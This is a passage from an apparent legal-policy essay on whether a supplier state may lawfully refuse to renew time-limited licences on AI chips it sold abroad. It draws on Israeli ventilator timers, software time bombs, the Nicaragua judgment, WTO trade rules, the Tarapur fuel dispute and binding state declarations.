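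The law also lets doctors decline to restart continuous treatment that stopped by accident. A similar rule for chips would favour Supplier if a power cut stopped them under Petrie's 2025 design, because Supplier would only be declining to restart them.

Ravitsky repeats critics' charge that the timer amounts to the "displacement of ethics by trickery" because it makes withdrawal look like withholding, so that doctors can do what their principles forbid. Carmel Shalev (2012), in *End-of-Life Care in Israel*, criticised the law's "culturally unique legal artifices". Some religious authorities don't accept the distinction between withdrawing and withholding treatment. *The Halakhic Heartbeat at the Edge of Life* cites a ruling by Rabbi Moshe Feinstein that one must use all available means to extend a patient's life, even by moments.

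Barilan gives an example that makes the artificiality easier to see. When hospital staff move a patient between rooms, they often use a portable ventilator powered by the pressure in an oxygen tank. Someone has to keep changing the tanks, so this treatment already comes in cycles, and a patient could refuse the next tank. The committee never discussed this. Unlike a timer, which runs out after a period someone chose, a tank runs out because the patient has used the oxygen. An expiring licence is like the timer. Running the chip uses up the allowance but nothing that the chip physically needs, and Supplier could have made the allowance ten times larger at no cost.

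Barilan concludes from the Israeli experience that a machine's design determines which interventions count as active and which as passive. This is a serious problem for premise 1. If a timer alone gave a legal advantage, any government that wanted to be able to shut down foreign equipment would have one built in, and a shutdown that would otherwise be an act would count as an omission.

Ravitsky replies to the charge of trickery that the procedure can matter morally in its own right. A court may refuse to convict a guilty person because the police obtained the evidence improperly, even though the conviction would be just. Similarly, Jewish religious law can accept that it is right for a suffering patient to die and still forbid a human being to cause the death. The timer removes this objection to the method and isn't needed to disguise a bad outcome.

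This is a good reply for ventilators, but it works only where the outcome is already acceptable. Israeli law lets doctors leave the timer to run out only when a terminally ill patient's own words, or other evidence the law recognises, show that the patient does not want to live longer. In case A, Recipient wants its chips to keep running, and the two states disagree about whether Supplier may stop them. Supplier could use Ravitsky's argument more easily if both states had joined an AI agreement that provided for a pause, because Recipient would then have accepted the outcome and the timer would only be the method of carrying it out.

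Israeli courts have since found ways to reach the same outcome without timers. The Jerusalem Post's *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested* reported that technical problems had delayed the timers that engineers at the Sheba Medical Center were developing. In 2014 a patient with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, asked to come off a ventilator. According to *Advance Directives in Israel* (2023), the court accepted the attorney general's suggestion that doctors leave the machine connected and slowly lower the oxygen to 21%, the level in ordinary air, which would be too little to keep the patient alive.

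Another judge allowed the same thing in 2025 for Michael Podolsky, a 44-year-old man with ALS who could move only his eyes. According to Ynetnews's *ALS patient undergoes court-approved euthanasia at Sheba hospital*, the judge held that this was not an active step like disconnecting the ventilator, because the doctors would reduce the treatment to a minimum and not add to it. The doctors had to ask Podolsky again before they began, and could proceed only if he clearly said yes.

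Turning down a dial is about as active as turning off a switch. The judge could call turning down the dial passive largely because Podolsky had asked for it and the law did not let doctors force treatment on him. Supplier would struggle to use the same reasoning if it commanded Recipient's chips to slow to 1% of their speed, however gradually.

### Time bombs in software

Software companies have long built timers and remote locks into the programs they license, usually to make sure customers pay. The resulting disputes are closer to case A than the medical disputes are, because the companies withheld or shut down technology for their own benefit and against the customer's wishes.

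The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a 1999 American model law that only Virginia and Maryland enacted, has separate rules for software that expires and software that the supplier shuts off after a breach. Section 605 lets a supplier build in an automatic restraint that prevents use, without warning, once the agreed period or number of uses has run out. If the contract ends for some other reason, the supplier must give reasonable notice before the restraint takes effect. Section 816 covers electronic self-help, which means shutting the software off as a remedy for the customer's breach of contract. The original version allowed this only if the customer had separately agreed to it and had received 15 days' notice. In 2002 the drafters banned it altogether.

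The drafters drew the line according to why the software stops, so these sections don't simply allow automatic expiry and forbid remote disablement, as a comparison with cases A and B might suggest. Section 605 does not authorise a supplier to use an automatic restraint as a remedy for breach. For example, a customer might have a three-year contract for software that needs a new code every week. If the supplier withholds the code in week ten because the customer has broken a condition, the agreed period hasn't run out, and the supplier can't rely on section 605 just because it used a timer. If the contract itself lasted a week, the supplier could let it end.

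On this approach, whether refusing renewal is an omission would depend largely on whether Recipient's bargain lasts for seven days or for the life of the chip. Supplier wrote "seven days" on the licence, but Recipient bought the chip outright. A court would have to look at the rest of the agreement to decide which period applies.

The court cases support the same conclusion, although they are few and old, and two of them were early-stage rulings. In Franks & Son v Information Solutions (1988), a federal court in Oklahoma ordered a supplier not to use a "drop dead" device hidden in its software, because the customer had not known about it when making the contract. In litigation brought by American Computer Trust Leasing in Minnesota, a supplier had remotely shut off software that farm-equipment dealers had stopped paying for. In 1991 the court rejected the dealers' claims that this was wrongful,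 because the contract gave the supplier the right to stop them using the software if they didn't pay.

In North Texas Preventative Imaging v Eisenberg (1996), a supplier in a dispute with a medical-imaging business sent it an update disk containing code that would disable the software after a certain date. The business sued under the federal computer-fraud statute, and a court in California let the claim go forward.

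If the method of disabling the software had decided these cases, we would expect the opposite results. The supplier in Minnesota accessed its customers' computers and shut down working software, much as Supplier does in case B, and it won. The supplier in California only had to wait for a date to pass, but it had to defend itself against a claim of computer fraud. The customers in Minnesota had signed a contract that allowed the shutdown, while the customer in California said it had never agreed to the timer.

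These were disputes between companies under American law and don't bind states, but they suggest how Recipient might answer premise 1 in case D, where the timer also arrived in an update. Supplier's refusal to issue the next licence would still be an omission on the narrow view, but Recipient could base its complaint on the update, an action it never agreed to. In case A, Recipient knew about the timer when it bought the chips. It has no hidden update to complain about, so it would probably have to find a duty to renew to show that the refusal was unlawful.

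## The freedom to stop supplying

Even if a court accepts premise 1 and treats Supplier's refusal to sign another licence as an omission, this alone would gain Supplier very little. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state is responsible for an omission on the same terms as for an action. The Commission says in its commentary on Article 2 that "no difference in principle exists between the two", and notes that states have faced claims over omissions at least as often as over actions.

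### Which obligation did the state breach?

The Commission's examples come from the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. In 1979 militants overran the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The Court held Iran responsible for the "inaction" of its authorities, who had failed to take steps the situation plainly called for.

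Albania had a duty to warn ships of a danger it knew about, and Iran had a duty to protect the embassy. Without those duties, their inaction would not have been a breach, which supports premise 2. Recipient would have to establish a very different duty, one to keep another country's computers running.

Sometimes a state is responsible for an action and an omission taken together. The Commission's example is a 1907 convention on naval mines, which lets a neutral state lay mines off its own coast but requires it to notify other states. A state that lays mines without notifying them breaches the convention. Supplier did something similar in Case D when it added a timer to Recipient's chips without disclosing it. However, the duty to notify is express in the 1907 convention, and Recipient would need to find such a duty that covers chips.

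So classifying the refusal as an omission and the disable command as an action does not settle whether either is lawful. The design matters because it changes which obligations Recipient can rely on. When Supplier sends a command to machines in Recipient's data centre, Recipient can invoke the rules that require states to stay out of one another's territory. Those rules fit badly when an official in Supplier's capital has merely left a file unsigned, so in case A Recipient has to look mainly for a rule about trade or supply. Other obligations apply whichever mechanism Supplier uses. If a treaty guaranteed that the chips would work for five years, a lapse in the second year would breach it just as a command would.

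### Retorsion or countermeasure?

If Supplier has no obligation to renew the licences, letting them lapse is retorsion at worst. The Commission's commentary on *Countermeasures* lists limiting diplomatic contacts, imposing embargoes "of various kinds" and withdrawing voluntary aid among typical acts of retorsion. The last two are refusals to supply something. The Commission adds that the motive is irrelevant as long as the act is compatible with the state's obligations, so Supplier may stop out of anger or for commercial advantage.

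The International cyber law: interactive toolkit, an online reference work for lawyers, defines retorsion more narrowly, as an "unfriendly but nevertheless lawful act" by an aggrieved state against a wrongdoer. Recipient has done Supplier no wrong, so case A would not be retorsion under this definition. It would still be lawful, because a state does not need to have been wronged before it does something that breaks no obligation.

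If the refusal breaks an obligation, Supplier needs an excuse and would probably argue that the refusal is a countermeasure. It would have to meet the conditions set out earlier: a prior wrong by Recipient, a call to comply, notice with an offer to negotiate, proportionality and, as far as possible, reversibility.

According to the Commission's commentary, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, and if it misjudges the other state's conduct, even honestly, it becomes the wrongdoer. A state may take urgent steps without notice only where notice would defeat their purpose, as when it freezes assets that the wrongdoer could otherwise move abroad within hours. Proportionality depends on the injury, the seriousness of the wrong and the rights at stake. If the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states, Supplier must suspend the measure while the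 case proceeds.

Suppose Recipient promised to let Supplier's inspectors count the chips and then turned them away. Supplier could fairly easily defend refusing to license fifty chips that it had reason to think were missing, but it would have more trouble defending a refusal to license all 10,000.

The rulings on proportionality leave some room for argument. In 1978 arbitrators upheld an American order suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles, after France stopped the airline Pan Am from switching aircraft in London. The order hurt Air France rather more than France's ban had hurt Pan Am, but the arbitrators also considered the importance of the principle in dispute. In 1997 the International Court of Justice was stricter. Hungary had broken a treaty by abandoning its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the river. The Court held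 the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

A lapse is largely reversible, since a new licence restarts the chip. Recipient cannot recover the lost weeks of computing, but the Commission accepts that a state may be unable to undo every effect. A command that burned out the chips would be much harder to defend, because irreparable damage could amount to punishment, which is not a permitted aim.

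If the refusal is only retorsion, Supplier can ignore all these conditions. It does not have to show that Recipient did anything wrong. It could stop all 10,000 chips over a minor quarrel, without warning, and never license them again. Supplier would gain this freedom from premise 4, but would lose it if Recipient could identify a single obligation that the refusal breaches.

### The American embargo on Nicaragua

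The best authority for such a freedom is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. Most of the judgment concerns American support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaragua's harbours, which the Court held unlawful, but Nicaragua had also complained about economic measures.

The United States began by ending its aid to Nicaragua, which had totalled more than $100 million between July 1979 and January 1981. The law authorising the aid required the president to certify that Nicaragua was not supporting violence or terrorism in other countries. The president certified this in September 1980, but in April 1981 the US government decided that it no longer could, and ended the aid. Nicaragua's finance minister put the cost at more than $36 million a year.

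In September 1983 the United States cut its quota for sugar imports from Nicaragua by 90%, a loss that Nicaragua's finance minister put at $15–18 million. On 1 May 1985 the president declared a total embargo on trade with Nicaragua and barred Nicaraguan ships and aircraft from the United States. Nicaragua also complained that American officials had opposed loans to it at two international development banks.

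Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they broke the rule against intervention. The Court said in one sentence that it was unable to regard such economic action as a breach of that rule. It gave no reasons, so the judgment is a poor guide to when economic pressure becomes coercion.

The Court gave fuller reasons on the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation. Nicaragua argued that the United States had defeated the treaty's purpose. The Court started from a principle very close to premise 3: a state may end its trade with another state whenever it chooses, unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation commits it to continue.

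The Court found that ending the aid did not defeat the treaty's purpose, because aid is voluntary and Nicaragua must have known that it depended on the president's opinion of its conduct. It found that the opposition to loans had too little to do with the treaty. The sugar cut removed nine-tenths of Nicaragua's quota, but the Court held that this did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. It held that the embargo did defeat that purpose, because it abruptly ended trade between the two countries while a treaty of commerce was in force.

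The embargo also breached the treaty article that gave each country's ships the right to enter the other's ports. The United States had given notice to end the treaty the day it declared the embargo, but the treaty required a year's notice. Nicaraguan ships therefore kept their right of entry for another year, but the embargo barred them immediately.

The treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The Court held that it could judge whether the embargo was necessary, because the treaty did not refer to what a party "considers necessary". The United States had criticised the same Nicaraguan policies for four years, and the Court saw no evidence that they had become a threat to US security in May 1985. The judges decided by twelve votes to three that the embargo had breached the treaty.

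This judgment's general principle directly supports premise 3. Its reasoning about aid also helps Supplier if Supplier told Recipient from the start that renewal would depend on Supplier's opinion of Recipient's conduct. Recipient would then be in much the same position as Nicaragua, which accepted aid on those terms and later lost it under them.

The embargo ruling shows, though, that even a general treaty can limit the freedom to stop supplying. The 1956 treaty was about friendship and trade, not a contract for particular goods, yet it made the embargo unlawful. If Supplier and Recipient had a similar treaty that covered licence renewals, Supplier might have to give a year's notice before it stopped signing. Each chip would need about 52 more licences in that time, so the fact that each licence lasts only seven days would not give Supplier a legal right to stop within seven days.

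### Export restrictions in trade law

Even without a bilateral treaty, Supplier and Recipient may both be bound by the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. It has been part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law since 1995.

The American cut to Nicaragua's sugar quota was lawful under the rule against intervention and the 1956 treaty, but unlawful under GATT. The International Court of Justice did not consider whether the cut breached GATT, because that fell outside its jurisdiction, but a GATT panel had ruled on the question two years earlier. According to SUNS (1984), a Geneva news service, the panel found that the United States had breached Article XIII by allocating Nicaragua only 6,000 tons. That article requires a country that uses quotas to divide the trade roughly as its suppliers would have shared it without them. The panel recognised that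 the cut was part of a wider quarrel but judged it only under GATT.

Article XI is the important rule for chips. It bans export prohibitions and restrictions other than duties, taxes and other charges, whether a government imposes them through quotas, export licences or "other measures". This qualifies premise 3. Supplier has no duty to sell anything to Recipient, but if both are WTO members, Supplier generally may not stop its companies from selling.

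GATT panels have read "other measures" broadly, including in a case about chips. In the 1980s Japan's government monitored what its chipmakers charged abroad and pressed them not to export below cost. A panel found in 1988 that this restricted exports contrary to Article XI, even though the companies were not legally obliged to follow the guidance. A government could therefore breach Article XI by pressing a manufacturer that held the signing key to stop renewing licences, even without ordering it to do so.

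In December 2022, China complained to the WTO that American controls on chips violated multiple provisions of GATT (Jaffe, 2026). The United States justified the controls on grounds of national security, and Supplier would very probably do the same.

#### The security exception

GATT's Article XXI lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment, or is taken in "time of war or other emergency in international relations".

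The word "considers" gives Supplier more freedom than the United States had under the 1956 treaty, but for decades it was unclear how much more. Nicaragua complained to GATT within days of the embargo. Its letter, circulated as GATT's *United States* (1985), cited Article XI among other provisions. The United States invoked the security exception. According to the journalist Chakravarthi Raghavan (1986), GATT's members agreed to appoint a panel only on the understanding that it would not examine whether the United States was entitled to use the exception or why it had.

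The panel could do little for Nicaragua on those terms. It concluded, SUNS (1987) reported, that the embargo had "a severe impact on the economy" and had halted trade between the two countries. But it could not judge whether the embargo was justified, and SUNS (1986) reported that GATT's governing council was unable to act on the panel's report. According to Raghavan (1986), the panel in effect suggested that members agree on a formal interpretation of Article XXI to prevent its excessive use. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice had rejected an American security defence of the same embargo a few months earlier.

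No panel interpreted the exception in Article XXI until 2019 (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*). In that case, Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods through its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that once a state invoked the exception, the panel had no jurisdiction to review the state's decision. The United States, a third party in the case, also thought the panel could not rule on the matter.

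The panel disagreed because Article XXI leaves only some questions to the state's judgment. The panel decides whether there is a war or an emergency. The state generally defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and cannot simply relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The state also decides whether its measure is necessary, provided that the link between the measure and those interests is not implausible.

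Russia won on this test because the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation between the two countries as involving armed conflict, and the restrictions were plausibly connected to the security of the border. Völkerrechtsblog's *Crossfire Commerce* lists three later cases in which panels used the same approach, including one about American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

Supplier would find the test harder to meet because it is at peace with Recipient. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they give rise to military interests or concerns about public order. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely a state has to explain which security interests are at stake. It would not be enough for Supplier to say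 that Recipient is becoming a serious competitor in AI.

Supplier might do better with the exception for military supplies. If Recipient's army trained its models in the data centre, Supplier could argue that the chips indirectly supplied a military establishment. The panel thought this part of the exception required a close and genuine relationship between the measure and its aim. Supplier could probably meet that standard for chips in a military laboratory. The standard would be harder to meet for a commercial data centre with a few military customers, and very hard for one that mostly served hospitals and banks.

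Supplier could not easily avoid the question by calling its refusal a countermeasure. The Commission notes in its commentary on *Countermeasures* that WTO members need authorisation before they suspend trade obligations in response to another member's failure to comply with a WTO ruling. A state with a WTO grievance is supposed to use the WTO's procedures rather than enforce its rights by itself.

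Even if Recipient wins its case, its chips might stay idle. Since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a losing state can block a panel's ruling by appealing. The United States did this after losing the steel and aluminium cases. Article XI therefore affects whether Supplier's refusal is lawful more than whether Supplier can avoid consequences for it.

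### Goods already delivered

The US embargo on Nicaragua and the WTO cases concerned goods that had not yet reached their destination. In case A, Recipient has already paid for the chips and has them in its data centre. Premise 4 compares refusing a renewal with ending a supply contract, and the strength of that comparison depends on how much this difference matters.

Suppose Recipient has paid $300 million for 10,000 chips, at $30,000 each, and the chips would normally be useful for five years, or 260 weeks.

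If Recipient had instead subscribed to computing in Supplier's own data centres, at the same total cost, it would have paid about $1.15 million a week. If Supplier ended the subscription after ten weeks, Recipient would have paid for only those ten weeks. A weekly lease would work much the same way, except that the chips would be in Recipient's building and Recipient would have to return them. In either case, Supplier would clearly be ending a trade relation, which the International Court of Justice said a state may do.

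In case A, Recipient bought the chips outright. If Supplier stops renewing the licences after ten weeks, Recipient loses 250 of the 260 weeks of use it paid for, a loss of about $288 million. It still owns the chips, but they have little value without licences. An ordinary embargo does not have this effect on a buyer who has already received the goods. Recipient can therefore argue that Supplier is undoing a past sale, not merely refusing a new one.

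This is a strong complaint about fairness, and perhaps about breach of contract, but a weaker one in international law. Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's articles, an act that violates a state's own law is not internationally wrongful unless it also breaches an international obligation. If Supplier's law governed the sale, Recipient might win damages for breach of contract in Supplier's courts without showing any internationally wrongful act. If Recipient could show that Supplier had breached an international obligation, the large loss would increase the compensation Supplier owed.

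Delivery also creates a problem for Supplier's own argument. To use the principle from the Nicaragua case, Supplier wants to treat each licence as a new supply, which it may stop like any other trade. But if the licence is a new supply of goods, refusing it looks like an export restriction, and Article XI applies. Supplier could argue instead that the export ended when the chips arrived, which would help it under Article XI but make it hard to explain which trade relation it was ending.

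Supplier's best answer is probably that renewing a licence is a service. It could then claim that it is ending a continuing relationship without restricting the export of any goods. GATT covers only goods, and the WTO's separate agreement on services has no general ban on export restrictions. This answer is plausible because Supplier sends Recipient only a signed file, with nothing for a customs officer to inspect.

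Recipient would reply that the service's only use is to unlock goods it has already bought, and that Supplier created the need for it. Recipient could also challenge the system before any licence lapsed. If Supplier let companies export chips only with a timer inside, that condition might itself restrict exports under Article XI. These arguments appear to be untested, and a panel could reasonably rule for either side.

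### Three recent cut-offs

Governments have recently cut off, or might cut off, several kinds of technology that foreign customers depend on. The cases differ in how much the customer already possessed.

The US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 left Anthropic's customers without a service for nineteen days, from 12 June to 1 July. They lost no equipment of their own, because the models ran on Anthropic's side. This is a very clear case of stopping future supply, but it is a poor guide to case A, where Recipient owns the chips and supplies the building and electricity.

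Chip-design software is a closer match. Engineers use it to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip, and a few companies dominate the market. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told suppliers, including Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed export licences to serve customers in China. It lifted the requirement in early July, after the two governments reached a trade deal in which China agreed to ease its controls on rare-earth exports.

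Customers usually license this software for a fixed term and run it on their own computers, where a licence file controls how long it works. A Chinese company in the middle of its term could in principle keep using what it had installed, but without updates or technical help. At the end of the term, it would have been in almost the same position as Recipient in case A, except that it had licensed the software only for that term, while Recipient bought its chips outright.

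China's Commerce Ministry objected that the cut-off was discriminatory and undermined the truce the two countries had agreed in Geneva in May. We would expect this kind of objection if premise 3 is right, because China appealed to a commitment and to unequal treatment rather than to a general right to American software. But the objection is only modest evidence about the law, because governments often choose their public arguments for political effect, and China restricts exports too, so it had little reason to claim that exporters must keep supplying.

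The F-35 fighter jet is the best comparison for goods that a buyer has received, paid for and keeps on its own territory. In March 2025 some European politicians worried that the United States could switch their jets off remotely. The American office that runs the programme denied that the jets had a kill switch. Critics replied that the United States would not need one. The jets depend on American spare parts, software updates and data files that help them recognise enemy radars and missiles. If that support stopped, a country could keep flying its jets for a time, but they would gradually become less useful, and then fewer would be able to fly.

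If a state may stop that support, it may sometimes leave a buyer with expensive equipment that no longer works properly. This helps Supplier because it means delivery and payment alone do not create a right to everything the equipment will later need. But the comparison is imperfect, because a jet needs new parts when old ones wear out and new data when adversaries buy new radars, while a chip needs a new licence only because someone designed it that way. This difference probably does not create a duty to renew, since the principle in the Nicaragua judgment does not depend on why the customer needs the next delivery, but it does give Recipient a better argument that Supplier took something away and did not just stop helping.

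American arms contracts distinguish between what the government has delivered and what it has not. Many F-35 buyers, though not the original partner countries, order their jets from the US government on its standard arms sales terms. Those terms let the government cancel or suspend an order in unusual and compelling circumstances when the US national interest requires it, but only before it has delivered the equipment or performed the service.

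Supplier could put the same clause in its chip sales contracts and describe each renewal as a service. It could then refuse the next licence in case A, because it would not yet have performed that service. The clause would not help in case B, because the disable command would stop chips that Supplier had already delivered, during a week it had already licensed.

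## When there is a duty to renew

A buyer is unlikely to spend $300 million on machines that another government can stop at will, so Supplier may have to promise more than the United States does in its arms-sales terms. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice recognised that a state is free to end trade unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to continue. If Supplier had such an obligation, refusing the next licence would be a breach.

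### Reactor fuel for Tarapur

The closest precedent is a dispute about uranium. In August 1963 the United States agreed to help India build a nuclear power station at Tarapur, with two American reactors and a loan of up to $80 million. The reactors needed enriched uranium, which India did not produce. The agreement was the first in which the United States promised to supply all the fuel a foreign plant needed. Its text is in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a volume of congressional hearings.

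Under Article II, the United States would sell India enriched uranium for the station "as needed", up to a ceiling of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. In return, India agreed to run the station only on American fuel or material produced from it. The agreement lasted thirty years, until 1993.

The United States could suspend the agreement or end it early if India broke its promises on peaceful use and inspection and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time. Either country could also end the agreement if they failed to agree on terms for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to take over the inspections. Before ending it for that reason, the United States had to give India enough notice to arrange another source of power.

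In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor, not from Tarapur, but the test alarmed Congress, which passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978. After a grace period, the Act stopped the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from licensing fuel exports to countries like India unless all their peaceful nuclear sites were open to IAEA inspection. India accepted inspection at Tarapur but refused it at plants it had built itself.

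In May 1980 the Commission decided that it could not license two shipments for Tarapur. The president had the power to overrule it, and Carter (1980) did so in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, authorising nearly 40 tonnes of uranium. One of his reasons was that India might otherwise claim that the United States had broken the agreement and that India was therefore no longer bound by its promise not to reprocess the used fuel. Reprocessing would yield plutonium. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let them go ahead. Only one of the two had arrived by October 1982.

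In the Lok Sabha debate *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), India's external affairs minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, argued that a statute passed in 1978 could not apply retroactively to a 1963 agreement that had the force of a treaty. American officials had told an Indian delegation that April that existing US laws bound them, and had suggested ending the agreement by consent.

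International law favours India on this point. The rule that a state cannot plead its own law as an excuse also appears in Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Neither India nor the United States has ratified the convention, but the rule is also customary law, which binds all states. In American courts, a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty. The American officials may therefore have been right that they could not lawfully export the fuel, even if India was also right that withholding it would breach the agreement.

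The wording of the agreement also helped India. Article V, on equipment, applied "subject to applicable laws, regulations and license requirements" in both countries. Article II contains no such words about fuel, though it leaves the detailed terms to a separate contract. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher also testified at a U.S. Senate hearing on the shipments that India had met all its obligations under the agreement (*The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India*, 1980). The 1978 Act added a condition about plants the agreement did not cover. *Breach of an agreement*, an Indian editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, accepted that the United States had not formally broken its promise but argued that this condition had in effect abrogated it.

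*Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987), an article in the American Journal of International Law, is much less favourable to India's case. It calls India's legal position weak and suggests that India was probably bluffing when it warned that a halt in supplies would breach the agreement, cancel the inspections and end its promise of peaceful use. But India's first claim looks stronger than the other two. Failing to deliver promised fuel is a breach on its face, while it is much less clear that the breach would have freed India to make weapons from fuel it had already received.

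The two governments settled the dispute without going to court. In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead, and India agreed, as Rao explained in the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). France then caused a delay by asking for inspections to continue after 1993, which India refused. According to *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, the United States and India eventually waived their rights to supply and receive the fuel but left the rest of the agreement in place. The first French shipment arrived in May 1983.

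No judge decided whether the United States had breached its promise, because Rao had told parliament that India did not want to go to court. The episode is still evidence that a supplier may take such a promise seriously. Washington overruled its own regulator and then found a substitute supplier, when it could have denied that it had any duty to supply uranium. It also had strategic reasons, since it feared that the Soviet Union would step in.

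An express treaty promise is the strongest basis for a duty to renew. If Supplier had promised Recipient licences for five years, as the United States promised India fuel for thirty, Supplier would still be bound by that promise even if it passed a law against issuing them.

### Where fuel and licences differ

Tarapur resembles Recipient's data centre. India owned the station and ran it on its own territory, but needed continuing deliveries from another country to keep it working. Delivering fuel for ten years did not excuse the United States from delivering it in the eleventh. Similarly, a supplier that has promised five years of licences must keep signing them for all five years, however many it has already signed.

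The main difference is that India could get fuel elsewhere. France had suitable uranium, and the Christian Science Monitor's *India, US likely to part ways on nuclear accord* reported that Indian scientists claimed to have successfully tested a home-made fuel. India was tied to American fuel largely by its own promise. Recipient's chips accept only licences signed with Supplier's private key, so no other country could replace Supplier unless Supplier shared the key or the manufacturer had built the chips to accept a second one.

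A late licence would also harm Recipient more than late fuel harmed India. When American shipments were late, India ran the reactors at reduced power to make the fuel last. Rao complained that some delays were so long that they almost amounted to default. If licences lasted seven days and Recipient had no spares, its chips would halt as soon as the next licence was late. The two states could easily disagree about whether Supplier had refused to renew or was still processing the request, so a promise to renew would need a deadline.

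The United States was more cautious in its next nuclear agreement with India. According to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), it kept a legal right to end cooperation unilaterally and gave India only political assurances about when it would use that right. If Supplier drafted its promise this way, Recipient would have some diplomatic protection but probably no duty it could enforce against Supplier.

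### Spare parts for Iran's airliners

The recipient may also be able to use a treaty that does not mention chips. The 1956 treaty at issue in *Nicaragua* is one example, and Iran relied on a similar treaty in a more recent case about goods that need continuing support.

In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and announced that it would bring back its sanctions. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice under the two countries' 1955 treaty of amity and commerce. The treaty prohibited either country from restricting exports to the other unless it restricted the same exports to all third countries.

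Iran asked the International Court of Justice to suspend the US sanctions while it considered the case. In *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2018), the Court granted a much narrower order. The United States had to remove any obstacles that the May measures created to exporting medicines and medical devices, food and agricultural commodities, and what Iran needed to keep its civil aircraft safe. For aircraft, the order covered spare parts, equipment and "associated services (including warranty, maintenance, repair services and inspections)", as quoted in WorldECR's *ICJ grants Iran’s plea for ‘provisional measures’ in US sanctions re-imposition case*. The United States also had to grant the necessary licences, according to European Sanctions' *ICJ grants stops to US Iran sanctions on medicine, food & aviation* (2018).

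The part about aircraft is close to case A. Iran already had the aircraft but could not fly them safely without a continuing supply of foreign parts and services, which often required American export licences. The order also weakens Supplier's trade-law argument that renewing a licence is a service and therefore separate from the sale of the chip. The Court treated maintenance and inspections together with the parts because an aircraft needs both.

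But the order was provisional, so Iran had to show only that its treaty rights were plausible and that waiting for a final judgment risked irreparable harm. The Court found such a risk because people might die without medicine, food or safe aircraft. Iran's ordinary commercial losses did not meet that test. Recipient could perhaps get a similar order for chips that run a hospital's systems, but would find it much harder to get one for chips that train a commercial model.

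The United States responded by withdrawing from the treaty, as Steptoe's *US withdraws from Treaty of Amity with Iran* recounts. The treaty required a year's notice, and the case continued after the treaty ended. In February 2021 the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction. A commerce treaty can therefore firmly support a duty to renew if one of its rules covers the refusal, but Supplier can usually end the duty for the future by giving notice.

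### A promise made in public

Suppose there is no treaty, but Supplier's president announces at a summit that Supplier will renew the licences of every buyer that keeps its chips out of weapons programmes. A statement like this can bind a state even if nobody accepts it or gives anything in return.

The leading authorities are the International Court of Justice's 1974 *Nuclear Tests* judgments. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and several ministers said publicly that the 1974 series would be the last. The Court held that France had intended to bind itself and that other states were entitled to rely on its word. Since France now had a legal duty to stop, the Court concluded that it had nothing left to decide.

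The Court also said that judges should interpret such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action. It took this approach in 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist that his government would accept a mediation commission's decision even if it put the border through Bamako, Mali's capital. The judges held that this did not bind Mali, partly because the two countries could easily have made a formal agreement instead.

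That reasoning is a problem for Recipient, which negotiated the purchase of 10,000 chips and could have asked for a written promise of renewal. If the sale documents contain none, a court will hesitate to find one in a speech. The principle is well established, but Recipient would need a clear and specific statement from someone with authority to bind Supplier, such as its president or foreign minister. A statement such as "We will renew every licence until 2031" might be enough, but "We are a reliable partner" would not.

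Even a binding declaration may not be permanent. Under the International Law Commission's 2006 principles on such declarations, a state may not revoke one arbitrarily, and it matters how far others have relied on it. Supplier would therefore be freer to withdraw its promise before Recipient bought the chips than after.

### Good faith and estoppel

Recipient might instead argue that Supplier's past conduct led it to expect renewal. After a hundred weekly licences, a sudden refusal may well seem like bad faith. But the International Court of Justice has held that good faith is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist. It governs how states perform duties they already have. If Supplier had to renew on request, for example, good faith would prevent it from deliberately ignoring the requests.

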